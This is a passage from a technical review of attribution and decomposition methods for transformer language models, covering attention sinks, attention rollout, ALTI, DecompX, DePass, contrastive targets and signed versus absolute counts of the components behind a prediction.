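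The main tests also never removed tokens like the first one in a text, which draw attention regardless of their content. When Cunningham and Cirone allowed these tokens to be removed, deleting the tokens with the largest attention weights made the models collapse immediately. They count this against attention weights because these tokens carry little meaning. By the standard of a removal test, though, the largest weights were correctly placed on the tokens the models needed most. The advantage of contribution weights therefore holds for tokens with content.

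A regression on Llama-3.1-8B shows which factors make contributions differ. Each figure is the share of the variance in contribution weights that the given factor, or product of factors, explains:

| Factors | All tokens | First token | Other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.055 | 0.079 | 0.449 |
| Relative norm | 0.000 | 0.027 | 0.000 |
| Cosine | 0.036 | 0.518 | 0.028 |
| Weight × norm | 0.489 | 0.157 | 0.579 |
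| Weight × cosine | 0.305 | 0.611 | 0.834 |
| Norm × cosine | 0.020 | 0.725 | 0.021 |

For tokens other than the first, the attention weight alone explains 0.449 of the variance in contribution weights. Multiplying it by the norm, as Kobayashi and colleagues did, raises this to 0.579, and multiplying it by the cosine instead raises it to 0.834. When the first token is included, the norm helps more than the cosine, probably because it corrects for that token's large weight and short value vector. All three factors together would explain all of the variance, because they make up the formula for the contribution weight. The table therefore shows how much a simpler score would miss if contribution weights are the right measure, and the removal tests are needed to check whether they are.

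### Attention sinks

The first token in a text usually receives far more attention than its content would justify. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. In Llama-3.1-8B, the first token receives 71% of the attention on average. Part of the reason is that attention weights must sum to one, so a head has to put its attention somewhere even when no token is relevant. The first token's value vectors are short, so in a norm-based analysis, attention to it appears to add little to the output. Kobayashi and colleagues interpreted the separators in BERT this way, as a signal to collect no information.

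Cunningham and Cirone found that the direction of these short vectors matters. The first token's value vectors had an average cosine of about −0.2 with those of later tokens, whereas later tokens' vectors had a cosine of about +0.2 with one another. They then shrank the first token's value vectors in layers 2 to 30 of the Llama model, on 128 texts of 1,024 tokens each. Perplexity rose steadily as the vectors shrank, so they affect the model's predictions despite being short.

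Cunningham and Cirone suggest that the first token cancels noise. A head gives small weights to many irrelevant tokens, and their contributions add up because their value vectors partly agree in direction. The first token's value vector subtracts from that sum. In one head, the shortest outputs pointed away from the later tokens' shared direction. When they set the first token's value vector to zero, the same outputs all pointed roughly along that direction.

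The perplexity result shows that the first token affects the model's predictions, but it is weaker evidence that the effect comes from the part of the token's value vector that opposes the shared direction. The vector also has a part perpendicular to that direction, and shrinking the vector reduces both parts. Removing only the opposing part would be a more direct test.

Cunningham and Cirone also found that a head's output is shortest when the first token gets most of the attention but not all of it. They approximate the output's length as

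‖o‖² ≈ α²s² + 2α(1 − α)γ + (1 − α)²κ²

where α is the first token's weight, s is the length of its value vector, κ is the typical length of the other tokens' combined vector and γ is the dot product of the two. Suppose s = 0.5, κ = 1 and γ = −0.1, which corresponds to a cosine of −0.2. The output's length falls from 1 at α = 0 to a minimum of 0.41 at α = 0.76, then rises to 0.5 at α = 1. The researchers attribute this minimum to the opposing directions, but vectors at right angles produce one too. With γ = 0, the output is shortest at α = 0.8, with a length of 0.45. The case for opposition therefore depends on the measured cosines.

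The first token's average contribution in Llama-3.1-8B is nevertheless positive, at 0.142, though much smaller than its attention weight of 0.708. A token can oppose all the others and still have a positive share, because its own vector is part of the output that defines the sign. In the numerical example with γ = −0.1, the first token's share becomes positive once its weight exceeds 0.29. The average contribution alone doesn't show the opposition, which is visible in the cosines between individual value vectors.

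### Chaining scores across layers

All of these scores describe a single layer. To trace an output back to the input tokens, one has to combine layers, and the standard way to do this with attention weights is attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema introduced in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020). It has three steps:

1. Average each layer's attention weights over its heads to get a matrix A, with one row per position.
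2. Replace A with ½A + ½I, where I is the identity matrix, to account for the residual connection.
3. Multiply the matrices of all layers together. The row for the last position gives a score for every input token.

Each layer's matrix has no negative entries, and each of its rows sums to one. The matrices therefore omit the sign of each layer's effect, and their product can't show whether a whole path raises or lowers the target score. If a token weakens a component that lowers the score, the token raises the score along that path. The product can't distinguish this path from one with a single negative effect or none.

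Rollout doesn't use the model's output. For image classifiers, it gives the same scores whichever class has the highest logit, as *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) points out. *AtMan* (2023) applies rollout to a generative model by appending the target text to the prompt and adding up the attention from those positions. On SQuAD, where the answer to a question lies in a passage, rollout reached a mean average precision of 23.1 at finding the relevant text, compared with 73.7 for the paper's own method, which manipulates attention and uses the resulting change in the output.

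Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà introduced ALTI (Aggregation of Layer-Wise Token-to-Token Interactions) in 2022 to take value vectors into account. It scores each vector in a sum by how much the sum's L1 norm would shrink without that vector, with negative values set to zero. FlashTrace uses the same formula. ALTI then divides the scores by their total and combines the resulting matrices across the whole model. *Information Flow Routes* (Ferrando and Voita, 2024) uses only the scores between neighboring nodes. It starts from the last position's final vector, keeps every incoming vector whose score exceeds a threshold, and repeats this from each kept node. The result is a graph of the paths that led to a prediction.

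This takes a single forward pass. For 50 examples of the task in which a model must predict "Mary" instead of "John", it took 5 seconds, while a search by ablation took 8 minutes. The graphs contained most of the attention heads that earlier experiments had linked to the task, along with several heads that were active on nearly every prompt. Ferrando and Voita removed these general-purpose heads by subtracting the results for prompts with three different names.

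ALTI's score depends on direction, but setting negative values to zero hides conflicts. In the FlashTrace example, components A and B both scored 0, so after normalization C would receive 100% of the credit. A scored 0 only because its vector was so long compared with the sum. This should be rare in practice, since most components write vectors that are short compared with the residual stream. But a vector that points directly against the sum gets zero however short it is, so a suppressing component can be missing from the graph.

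### Why nonnegative chains lose the target

Multiplying many nonnegative matrices causes a further problem. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, investigated methods that pass relevance backward through image classifiers. Many of these methods use a version of layer-wise relevance propagation that keeps only positive contributions. If M₁, M₂, … are the matrices that redistribute relevance in each layer, the scores for the input are

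M₁M₂ … Mₙ t

where t is a vector that selects the class under study. The target enters the calculation only through t.

Sixt and colleagues proved that a product of nonnegative matrices approaches a rank-one matrix as the chain gets longer, provided that the matrices themselves approach a limit with no column of zeros and no two columns at right angles. The columns of a nonnegative matrix span a cone, and each further multiplication forms nonnegative combinations of these columns, so the results stay inside the cone. Under the theorem's conditions, the cone narrows toward a single direction. A rank-one matrix can be written as cγᵀ, and multiplying it by a target vector t gives c(γᵀt), the fixed vector c times a number. Changing the target then changes the overall scale of the scores but not how they are distributed across the inputs.

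For example, let every layer use the matrix with rows (0.8, 0.3) and (0.2, 0.7), and let (1, 0) and (0, 1) select two classes. After one layer, the first input gets 80% of the relevance for the first class and 30% for the second. After ten layers, the figures are 60.04% and 59.94%.

In experiments on 200 images with VGG-16 and ResNet-50, two standard image classifiers, methods with this problem produced almost the same picture for the correct class and a randomly chosen one. The two methods that avoided this collapse were DeepLIFT and the signed version of relevance propagation, which is equivalent to gradient times input in these networks. DeepLIFT propagates finite differences from a reference, as DeltaTrace does, and lets positive and negative relevance affect each other. When Sixt and colleagues changed DeepLIFT to handle positive and negative relevance separately, it collapsed too, which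 is good evidence that mixing the signs prevents the collapse.

Negative entries don't always prevent collapse. A common variant of relevance propagation, which weights positive contributions by 2 and negative ones by 1, still collapsed. Larger weights on both prevented this but made the pictures noisy. Subtracting one class's scores from another's at the end didn't solve the problem, because earlier steps had already lost the information. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) disputes this diagnosis and argues that these methods show which input information a decision uses, rather than scoring the inputs.

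### How far the argument applies to transformers

Sixt and colleagues didn't test transformers. Attention rollout also multiplies nonnegative matrices, but its scores don't depend on a target to begin with. They lose the differences between positions instead, as all rows of the product become alike and every position gets the same ranking of input tokens.

*Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (Biccari, Huang and Zuazua, 2026) measured this in transformers that predict a person's age from 72 blood measurements and similar variables. Its coefficient, which is 1 if two rows have no overlap and 0 if all rows are identical, fell from 0.17 with 3 layers to 0.00076 with 11 and 0.0000015 with 20, while the models' accuracy barely changed. Much of this decline comes from the way rollout treats the residual connection. If all positions attended in the same way, the term ½I would halve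 the coefficient at every layer, giving 0.125, 0.00049 and 0.00000095, which are close to the measured values. The measured values are therefore little evidence of what the models learned, though the trained models' shared ranking was further from uniform than that of untrained ones.

Language models add a causal mask, which prevents tokens from attending to later ones. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* that, without residual connections, rollout then converges exponentially to the first token, whatever the text. The first token can attend only to itself, so any score that reaches it stays there. Softmax gives every unmasked token a positive weight, so every other token passes some of its score to the first one at each layer.

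*A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) extended the proof to residual connections by replacing the fixed ½ with a separate attention share λ for each layer. As the number of layers grows without limit, the scores collapse onto the first token if and only if the sum of the λ values is infinite, so a fixed share of ½ still leads to collapse. Real models have finitely many layers, and their attention shares can be much lower than ½. In a 12-layer model, a share of ½ leaves only 0.02% of a token's score on the direct path through the residual connections, while a share of 18.8%, the average that Kobayashi and colleagues found for BERT-base, would leave 8%.

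Herasimchyk and colleagues compared rollout with the measured influence of each position in ten language models with 3 to 176 billion parameters. Their distance measure is 0 for identical profiles and 1 if all the influence is at the wrong end of the text. The distance averaged 0.62 for attention alone, 0.60 with a fixed share of ½, and 0.09 with shares estimated from the lengths of each model's own vectors. So with realistic shares, rollout doesn't collapse at these depths. But this doesn't show that rollout finds the relevant words, because the profiles are averages over many texts, and for half of the models the researchers removed all influence of content from the attention weights. Their main measure of influence is the norm of a gradient, so the comparison can't show whether a token supports or opposes the prediction.

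The rank-one argument is therefore a strong objection to long chains of fixed nonnegative matrices, but a weaker one to other transformer methods. The theorem doesn't cover AttnLRP, because AttnLRP passes on negative relevance. Methods that multiply attention weights by gradients and keep the positive part do build nonnegative matrices, but the gradients depend on the target, so the target affects every layer's matrix and not just the starting vector. DecompX avoids the problem by carrying whole vectors through the layers and reducing them to numbers only at the output.

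## Keeping the whole vector: decompositions carried through to the output

A decomposition method splits the hidden state at each position (its vector in the residual stream at a given layer) into a sum of vectors, one for each input token. These parts can also represent attention heads, neurons or other components. Each layer turns the parts into new parts that still add up to the model's actual vector. The method projects the parts onto an output direction only after the last layer, so the sign of each resulting score describes a contribution to the target score, rather than to the output of an attention layer as with contribution weights.

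### DecompX: from embeddings to class scores

Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2023), in *DecompX*, developed such a method for text classifiers like BERT. Let xᵢₖ be the part of position i's vector that comes from input token k, so that xᵢ = Σₖ xᵢₖ. Before the first layer, xᵢₖ is the token's whole embedding if i = k, and zero otherwise. DecompX carries the parts forward as follows:

1. **Attention:** Keep the attention weights from the actual run. The new part from token k at position i is Σⱼ αᵢⱼxⱼₖW, summed over heads, where W combines the head's value and output matrices. Token k can therefore reach position i through any position j that already carries some of it.
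2. **Residual connection:** Add each token's old part to its new one.
3. **Normalization:** Subtract each part's own mean, then divide by the standard deviation of the complete vector.
4. **Feed-forward network:** If a neuron has input a and output f(a), multiply each part's share of a by the slope f(a)/a. The results add up to f(a). Then repeat steps 2 and 3.
5. **Classification head:** After the last layer, treat the small network that produces the class scores in the same way. Every token gets one signed number per class, and these add up to the model's score for that class.

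Step 4 uses the slope of the straight line from the origin to the neuron's operating point. For the earlier neuron with a ceiling, this assigns 6 and −2 to the two tokens, the same values as relevance propagation.

Layers also add constant vectors, called biases, that belong to no token. DecompX divides each bias among the tokens in proportion to the absolute dot product between the bias and the token's part. Modarressi and colleagues found that this has only a slight effect on deletion tests but shifts the zero point of the scores. Whether a token with a small score counts as supporting or opposing a class can therefore depend on this rule, which they chose partly on the basis of preliminary results.

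In the main tests, Modarressi and colleagues masked growing shares of the highest-ranked tokens. On SST-2, a set of film-review sentences, BERT's accuracy fell to an average of 40.8% with DecompX's ranking, compared with 57.7% for ALTI and 64.5% for integrated gradients. DecompX also did best on the three other datasets. However, it was the only signed method in the comparison, because they reduced gradients to their L2 norms. Its lead could come from the signs, from the use of a target class or from more accurate tracing between layers.

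Further experiments support the tracing explanation. DecompX, which carries vectors forward, beat a method that reduces them to norms at every layer, even when DecompX ignored feed-forward networks and biases and both methods ended with a norm. Leaving out the classification head hurt DecompX more than leaving out the feed-forward networks or the biases. Without the head, DecompX scores each token by the norm of its final vector. This removes both the sign and the target class, so we can't tell from this experiment which of the two mattered.

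### DePass: a different rule for neurons

Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DePass*, applied the idea to decoder models such as Llama, which generate text. DePass also keeps the attention weights and normalization scales from the actual run, but it handles feed-forward networks differently. It takes the vector that each neuron actually wrote and divides it among the parts:

share of part m = exp(aₘ) / Σₙ exp(aₙ)

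where aₘ is the amount that part m added to the neuron's input.

DePass's shares are never negative. Suppose one token adds 2 to a neuron's input, another adds −1, and the neuron outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise. The input is then 1, and so is the output. DecompX credits the tokens with 2 and −1, while DePass credits them with 0.95 and 0.05. Both pairs add up to 1, so an exact total doesn't show that the individual contributions are right.

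We can compare the two methods by removing one token at a time from the neuron's input. Without the second token, the output would be 2, as DecompX's numbers imply. Without the first, it would be 0, which is close to DePass's remaining 0.05 and far from DecompX's −1. DePass can still give a token a negative final score, because the vector that the neuron writes may lower the target's logit, but it doesn't show that the second token reduced the neuron's output.

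Hong and colleagues compared their nonnegative softmax rule with one that divides a neuron's output in proportion to the signed contributions, much as DecompX does. They tested both on Llama-2-7B with factual prompts such as "Audible.com is owned by". Masking the top-ranked tenth of tokens changed the correct answer's probability by 80.8% with the softmax rule and 59.4% with the proportional rule, so the softmax rule ranked the most important tokens better. This may be because the test removes supporting inputs, and the proportional rule can exaggerate the effect of removing a neuron's main supporting input.

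Later results for DePass were less favorable. Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026) tested it on Llama-3.1-8B in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, using a measure that combines the effects of removing the top-ranked tokens and of keeping only those tokens (higher is better). DePass scored 16.3 on the same kind of factual prompts, below the 19.2 for averaged attention weights. On film reviews it scored −15.8, while a random ranking scored 1.5. The tests differ in that Jantsch and colleagues replaced embeddings with zeros, whereas Hong and colleagues built a new prompt from the remaining tokens. Still, the film-review result is good evidence that an exact sum doesn't guarantee a useful ranking.

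### One vector, several targets

A researcher who keeps the vector can choose the target afterward. Suppose a toy model completes "Can you stop the dog from", and its final vector has two parts, one contributed by the word "from" and one by "dog". The output directions are (1, 0) for "barking", (0, 1) for "crying" and (0.5, 1) for "being".

| Source | Vector | "barking" | "crying" | "being" | "barking" minus "crying" |
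|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "from" | (3, 3) | +3 | +3 | +4.5 | 0 |
| "dog" | (2, −1) | +2 | −1 | 0 | +3 |
| Total | (5, 2) | 5 | 2 | 4.5 | 3 |

The vector for "dog" raises "barking", lowers "crying" and leaves "being" unchanged. A single signed score shows only one of these effects. When the target is the logit of "barking", the word "from" gets the highest score, and it also has the largest norm (4.24, against 2.24 for "dog"). But "from" raises "crying" by the same amount as "barking", so it doesn't affect the choice between them, and "dog" accounts for the whole difference.

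Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, examined why GPT-2 continues "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". Explanations of "barking" alone usually gave the highest score to "from", the word just before the prediction. "From" indicates that a verb ending in "-ing" should follow, but many verbs fit. Using a contrastive target, the difference between two tokens' logits, removes this shared evidence. With this target, "dog" favored "barking" over "crying", and "stop" favored "barking" over "walking".

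For gradient times input, the contrastive score is the difference between the two tokens' separate scores. The contrastive gradient-norm score is the norm of the difference between the two tokens' gradients, which can't be calculated from their separate norms.

Yin and Neubig tested whether contrastive explanations help people by asking ten graduate students to guess which of two words GPT-2 had preferred. The students were right 61.4% of the time without an explanation, 64.0% with gradient times input and 65.6% with its contrastive version. For explanations based on erasing words, the contrastive version raised accuracy from 63.1% to 64.6%. These gains are small, but the students called the contrastive erasure scores useful much more often than the non-contrastive ones (65% against 47%).

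With a decomposition, changing the target needs no further run of the model. Hong and colleagues give DePass's scores for two possible continuations of "The capital of France is", and subtracting them gives the contrast:

| Token | "Paris" | "known" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start marker | −0.30 | +0.09 | −0.39 |
| "The" | +1.20 | +1.91 | −0.71 |
| "capital" | +8.94 | +6.00 | +2.94 |
| "of" | +1.02 | +1.41 | −0.39 |
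| "France" | +5.06 | +1.80 | +3.26 |
| "is" | +1.20 | +1.41 | −0.21 |

"Capital" contributes most to the logit of "Paris", but "France" contributes most to its lead over "known". The words "The", "of" and "is" raise the logits of both continuations, but they raise that of "known" more. Their scores are therefore positive for the logit of "Paris" and negative for its lead, even though both scores come from the same vectors.

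The target can also be a classifier's output instead of a token. Hong and colleagues trained a linear classifier to detect untruthful statements from hidden states, then used DePass to find which input tokens produced the untruthful signal. When they put a false statement in the prompt, Llama-2-7B's accuracy on a set of factual questions fell from 57.5% to 10.2%. Masking the tokens that DePass identified raised it to 43.1%, compared with 25.7% for an earlier method that masks the tokens whose own hidden states look untruthful. DePass did better in 10 of 12 combinations of model and dataset. The exceptions were two Qwen2 models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

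### The cost of storing vectors, and two ways around it

All these uses require a lot of storage as well as a choice of direction. With 1,000 tokens and vectors of 4,096 numbers, the ordinary hidden states take about 4 million numbers per layer. Splitting them by input token raises this to about 4 billion, although in a decoder about half of these are zero because tokens can't receive anything from later ones.

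*Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2023) introduced ALTI-Logit, which reduces vectors to scalars at each layer instead of carrying them through the whole model. It projects the vectors that attention brings to the last position onto the target's output direction, which gives a signed change in the logit for each source position. A position's vector already contains information from several input tokens, so ALTI-Logit divides the change among them using the nonnegative shares from ALTI, the method of *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022). If two positions add 10 and 4 to the logit, and a token makes up ½ of the first position's vector and ¼ of the second's, the token's score is 10 × ½ + 4 × ¼ = 6.

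This step added a sign to the norm-based methods, but only at the last stage. Suppose the 10 came from one token contributing +14 and another contributing −4. ALTI-Logit couldn't give the second token a negative score for this position, because every token's score has the same sign as the position's total. Its token scores also leave out what feed-forward networks write directly to the last position, so they don't add up to the full logit.

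Ferrando and colleagues tested ALTI-Logit with contrastive targets such as "has" minus "have", and measured how highly it ranked the word that determines the correct form. ALTI-Logit consistently did better than gradients and word erasure. A version without ALTI's shares did about as well overall, which suggests most of the improvement came from the signed projection. The shares helped mainly when the relevant word was far from the prediction.

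The projection also improved word matching in a German–English translation model. The error rate was 48.6% for attention weights, 41.4% for norms and 26.0% for signed changes in the reference translation's logits. The signed changes and the norms differ in more than sign, because the norms contain no information about which word the model should produce.

Jantsch and colleagues save storage by sending the target backward instead of sending the parts forward. If the frozen model turns a token's embedding x into Fx at the output, its contribution to a target with direction w is

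w · (Fx) = (Fᵀw) · x

Computing the right-hand side takes only one backward-propagated vector per position, however many tokens or components a researcher wants to score. On a set of questions with long passages, the backward method took 129 seconds, compared with 5,452 for DePass. Its scores differ from DePass's because it also follows the paths that determine attention weights and neuron activations. However, each new target requires another backward pass, while DePass's stored vectors can be projected onto any number of directions.

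### What stays frozen

DecompX and DePass give exact totals because they hold fixed everything that would make the parts interact. As with FlashTrace, a token gets no credit for redirecting attention to another token. It also gets no credit for changing the normalization scale, which matters for neurons that act mainly through the final normalization. A neuron with zero output contributes nothing, even if one token would have activated it and another prevented it from activating.

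The activation function's output is known, but there is no unique way to divide it among the inputs that jointly produced it, so DecompX and DePass can disagree even though both reproduce the model's logits. These methods therefore exactly describe a frozen copy of the model. Experiments are needed to determine how well that copy predicts the effect of removing a token.

### The differential Backpack: exact contributions by design

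The Backpack models mentioned earlier are built so that their last step needs no approximation. They compute logits from a weighted sum of fixed "sense" vectors for each word, and a transformer computes the weights from the context. In the original design, the weights come from a softmax and can't be negative, so the context can reduce a sense's contribution to almost nothing but can't subtract it.

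*Differential Backpack Language Models* replaces the softmax with differential attention. This mechanism comes from *Differential Transformer* (2024), where its purpose is to cancel noise that two attention patterns share, much as noise-canceling headphones do. The weights are

A = softmax(first scores) − λ · softmax(second scores)

where the model learns λ. In ordinary transformers the mechanism uses more computation and memory, according to *Understanding Differential Transformer Unchains Pretrained Self-Attentions* (2025). The differential Backpack uses it only for the sense weights.

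For example, when "bank" moves from a river context to a financial one, the weight of its finance sense rises from +0.33 to +0.46, and that of its river sense falls from −0.10 to −0.50. In a Backpack with ordinary softmax weights, the finance sense rises from +0.09 to +0.36, but the river sense only falls from +0.07 to +0.06.

A sense's contribution to a token's logit is the sense's weight times the dot product of the sense vector and the token's output direction, so a negative weight can still produce a positive attribution score. With a weight of −0.50, the river sense lowers the logits of words it would normally promote, such as "river", and raises the logit of any word whose output direction has a negative dot product with the sense vector.

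These contributions match, to numerical precision, the effect of actually removing one sense at one position while the other weights stay the same. Deleting the word "bank" from the prompt would also change how the transformer weights the remaining words, and the decomposition doesn't explain how the transformer computes those weights. The design that makes the decomposition exact also raises the model's perplexity to 23.5, compared with 21.1 for a transformer of the same size. Most of this gap exists because the sense vectors take up parameters that the comparison transformer uses for extra layers. Adding a feed-forward network after the weighted sum lowers perplexity by only 0.43 but makes the decomposition wrong by about two thirds.

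### Does a negative sign mean the model needs opposition?

Negative weights make up 45% of the total weight magnitude in the differential Backpack. Setting them to zero in the trained model raised perplexity from 23.5 to 350, but a model trained with softmax weights from the start reached 24.6.

The first number shows that the trained model depends on its negative weights, and the second shows that a model can do nearly the same task without any. Both can be true because training adjusts the sense vectors and the positive weights to the subtraction that follows. A negative score can correctly describe what an item does in a particular model, and removing it can severely harm that model, even if the behavior doesn't require opposition.

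The figure of 350 probably also overstates how much depends on the signs themselves, because the edit shrank the positive weights as well as removing the negative ones. After setting the negative weights to zero, the researchers rescaled each row to its original total, 1 − λ. With the average λ of about 0.85 and a 45% negative share, the positive weights in a typical row would add up to about 0.83 before the edit and 0.15 after it, less than a fifth as much.

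Removing the negative weights raised the loss by 2.45 nats after words with one meaning and by 2.24 after words with eight or more. This doesn't fit the explanation that the "bank" example suggests. If negative weights mainly suppressed wrong word senses, removing them should hurt most after ambiguous words. Negative weights also don't guarantee a benefit by themselves. A Backpack that used another formula for signed weights had a 39% negative share and a perplexity of 24.7, no better than the softmax version.

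## Counting the components behind one prediction: net totals and absolute totals

Unlike DecompX and DePass, direct logit attribution needs no rule for dividing a neuron's output among tokens, because it gives each component's output a single signed number. Counting the components behind a prediction is harder, because the count depends on whether their contributions must account for the net total or the absolute total. For the same 115 predictions, the count can be 53 or 23,971.

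### From a component's output to a logit

Oskin treats every component as one number multiplied by a fixed vector. A feed-forward neuron u has an activation aᵤ and writes aᵤcᵤ, where cᵤ is its output vector. An attention head gathers a list of numbers from the positions it attends to (64 of them in GPT-2 small). Each entry in this list is called a channel, and it too multiplies a fixed output vector. A component's contribution to token t follows in three steps:

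1. After the last layer, the residual stream is x = e + Σᵤ aᵤcᵤ, where e is the embedding.
2. The final normalization divides x by a scale s and multiplies each dimension by a learned gain γ.
3. The logit of token t is the dot product of the result with the token's output direction Uₜ.

If s keeps its value from the actual run, each term of the sum can go through steps 2 and 3 separately. The contribution of component u is then

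κᵤ = aᵤ × [cᵤ · (γ ⊙ (Uₜ − Ū))] / s

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors dimension by dimension and Ū is the average output direction over the vocabulary. Subtracting Ū removes whatever a component adds to all logits alike, which has no effect on the probabilities. For example, a neuron that raises the target's logit by 5 and the average logit by 4 gets a contribution of 1. The contributions of all neurons and channels add up to the net total, N. Oskin leaves the embedding out of the count.

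Keeping s fixed hides any effect a component has on the logit through s. Suppose component P writes (6, 0), component Q writes (0, 8), and the target's output direction is (1, 0). If s is the length of the stream, then s is 10 and the logit is 0.6. Direct logit attribution assigns all 0.6 to P and nothing to Q. But without Q, the length would be 6 and the logit would be 1, so Q lowers the logit by 0.4 just by making the stream longer.

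*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) measures this error for attention heads. It compares each head's attribution with its true direct effect, found by subtracting the head's output from the final stream and normalizing again. The attributions were off by about 49% of the true effect on average in the original model, and were exact in a version without normalization. The error matters for predicting what removing a head will do, but it doesn't change the counts below, because every contribution and the total are divided by the same s.

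The contributions add up to nearly the right total. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, studied how models learn to label sentences from a few examples in the prompt. On each prompt, the contributions of all heads and feed-forward layers summed to within 0.05 nats of the model's logit for the answer. In a worked example in *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026), the exact lead of one token over another is 4.31 logits, and the contributions total 0.04 more than that.

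### Three totals for the same predictions

Oskin's main model has the architecture of GPT-2 small, with 3,072 neurons and 768 attention channels in each of 12 layers, or 46,080 components. The 115 predictions are cases where the model gave its top token a probability of at least 0.3. Oskin ranked the components by contribution and counted how many it took to reach 90% of three different totals:

| Total | What it adds up | Components needed (median) | Share of the model |
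|---|---|---|---|
| Net | all contributions, with their signs | 53 | 0.1% |
| Positives only | positive contributions | 11,974 | 26% |
| Absolute | the sizes of all contributions | 23,971 | 52% |

The net and positives-only counts add the same components in the same order and differ only in where they stop. The absolute count also includes components with large negative contributions.

The counts differ so much because most contributions cancel. In this model, the negative contributions add up to 20 times the net at the median, so the positive ones must add up to about 21 times the net. Across all eighteen models, the median for the negative contributions is seven times the net. The 53 components supply 0.9 times the net, or about 4% of the positive total. The other 96% offsets the negative contributions and supplies the last tenth of the net.

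Oskin notes that the net count hardly depends on the 90% threshold. Across five models, lowering the threshold to 80% cut the count by 18–25%, and raising it to 99% increased the count by 16–25%. But this stability is partly a result of cancellation. The positive contributions total 21 times the net, so the running sum reaches 99% of the net almost as easily as 80%.

### Why a small net gives a small count

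A short list of contributions shows the arithmetic:

- three large supporters: +4, +3 and +2
- 1,000 small supporters: +0.1 each, or +100 in total
- 1,000 small opponents: −0.099 each, or −99 in total

The net is 10. The three large positive components add up to 9, which is 90% of the net. Reaching 90% of the positive total takes 894 components, and reaching 90% of the absolute total takes 1,793.

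The count of three is informative because three components are far larger than the rest, and the other 2,000 together add only 1. But it doesn't show that the prediction could do without the small supporters, because removing all of them while leaving the opponents in place would take the total from 10 to −90. The small components look dispensable only if supporters and opponents are removed together, which lowers the total by 1.

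A net count also gets smaller when the opponents get stronger, even if no supporter changes. If each small opponent contributed −0.104, the net total would fall to 5, and the two largest supporters would be enough to reach 90% of it. The apparent circuit would shrink from three components to two, while the absolute count would barely change, from 1,793 to 1,790. If the opponents cancelled the supporters exactly, the net total would be zero and there would be no meaningful net count.

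A small net count can therefore mean that few components matter or that many nearly cancel out. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* found both in an image classifier. Neurons with the same net contribution varied widely in their gross contribution, because some combined many small paths and others strong paths that mostly offset one another.

The net count can be very misleading. In one of Oskin's own training runs, the model had normal quality, but its predictions seemed to depend on only one or two components. This happened because four attention channels in an early layer wrote almost the same large vectors at every position, whatever the text. When Oskin subtracted each component's average output, the count rose to 94.

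Dividing by a small net is even riskier when a method does it repeatedly. If a component receives inputs of +5 and −4, the net is 1 and their shares are 500% and −400%. After three layers of this, one path could carry 125 times the original credit. Oskin notes that when Chen and colleagues used a purely signed denominator in their layer-by-layer method, its ranking became no better than chance. Chen and colleagues therefore keep the denominator above a fraction of the absolute total. Oskin's main count avoids the problem because it uses a single sum at the output. But when Oskin traced the inputs of individual components, the signed sum was zero or negative for a third of them, so those components had no net count.

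### Does the sign improve the ranking?

Oskin compared rankings by removing the top k components and measuring specificity, which is the drop in the target logit divided by the average absolute change in all other logits. A high value means the removal mainly affected the target logit.

| Components ranked by | Top 4 removed | Top 16 removed | Top 64 removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed contribution | 3.6 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
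| Absolute contribution | 2.0 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| Activation size | 2.9 | 3.0 | 2.7 |

The signed ranking did best at every size. The absolute ranking includes components with large negative contributions, and removing one of these can raise the target logit instead of lowering it. Ranking by activation size selects components with large outputs, and removing them disturbs many tokens.

These results are good evidence for keeping the sign when looking for supporters. They provide little evidence about whether opponents matter, because the measure penalizes a ranking for a rise in the target logit even when the effect is large. They also don't show which total to use, because the net and positives-only counts share one ranking. The specificity test therefore supports the order of the components but not the decision to stop after 53.

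### Components that a prediction needs, and components that are enough

Oskin tested whether the top-ranked components were necessary by removing increasing numbers of them until the model's top token changed. This took a median of 13 components, whereas removing random components changed at most 5% of predictions over the range tested.

The median of 13 covers only 73% of the predictions. In the other 27%, the model still gave the same answer after the entire set supplying 90% of the net total was removed, partly because the remaining components changed their outputs. Across all predictions, half had changed once 32 components were removed.

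The sufficiency test works the other way around. It keeps a few components at the position of the prediction, sets every other neuron and channel there to zero, and lets the survivors recompute their outputs. The other positions run as usual. Oskin searched for small sets that still produced the original token:

1. Start with the components whose removal changed the prediction.
2. If the token doesn't appear, find a member that has lost its inputs and restore the components that supplied them.
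3. Once the token appears, drop every member that the set can do without.

The search succeeded on 115 of 150 predictions, with a median of 8 components. Oskin had set aside another 12% of the 150 because the embedding alone gave the right token. For comparison sets of the same size, random components never reproduced the token, and those with the highest direct contributions did so only 7% of the time. This is strong evidence that a high direct contribution doesn't make a component sufficient. Many top-ranked components depend on the output of earlier ones, most of which the test removes.

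The test also removes the negative contributions, which total 20 times the net in the intact model. The positive contributions normally have to outweigh them, but the eight remaining components act at a position where almost nothing else is left. The result shows that eight components can produce the token under those conditions, but not that the other 46,072 have no effect in a normal run. The sets also aren't unique. When Oskin started the search from random components, it usually found another small set, and about a fifth of these shared no components with the original one.

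Oskin ran the same measurements on twelve models that other groups had trained. The table gives medians for six of them and for the main model:

| Model | 90% of net | 90% of absolute total | Needed | Sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oskin's main model | 53 | 23,971 | 13 | 8 |
| GPT-2 124M | 81 | 21,390 | 12 | 6 |
| OPT 125M | 31 | 3,291 | 6 | 16 |
| Gemma-3 1B | 208 | 66,695 | 22 | 2 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 162 | 122,212 | 14 | 4 |
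| Qwen2.5 7B | 191 | 210,394 | 9 | 2 |
| Mistral 7B | 330 | 194,783 | 34 | 2 |

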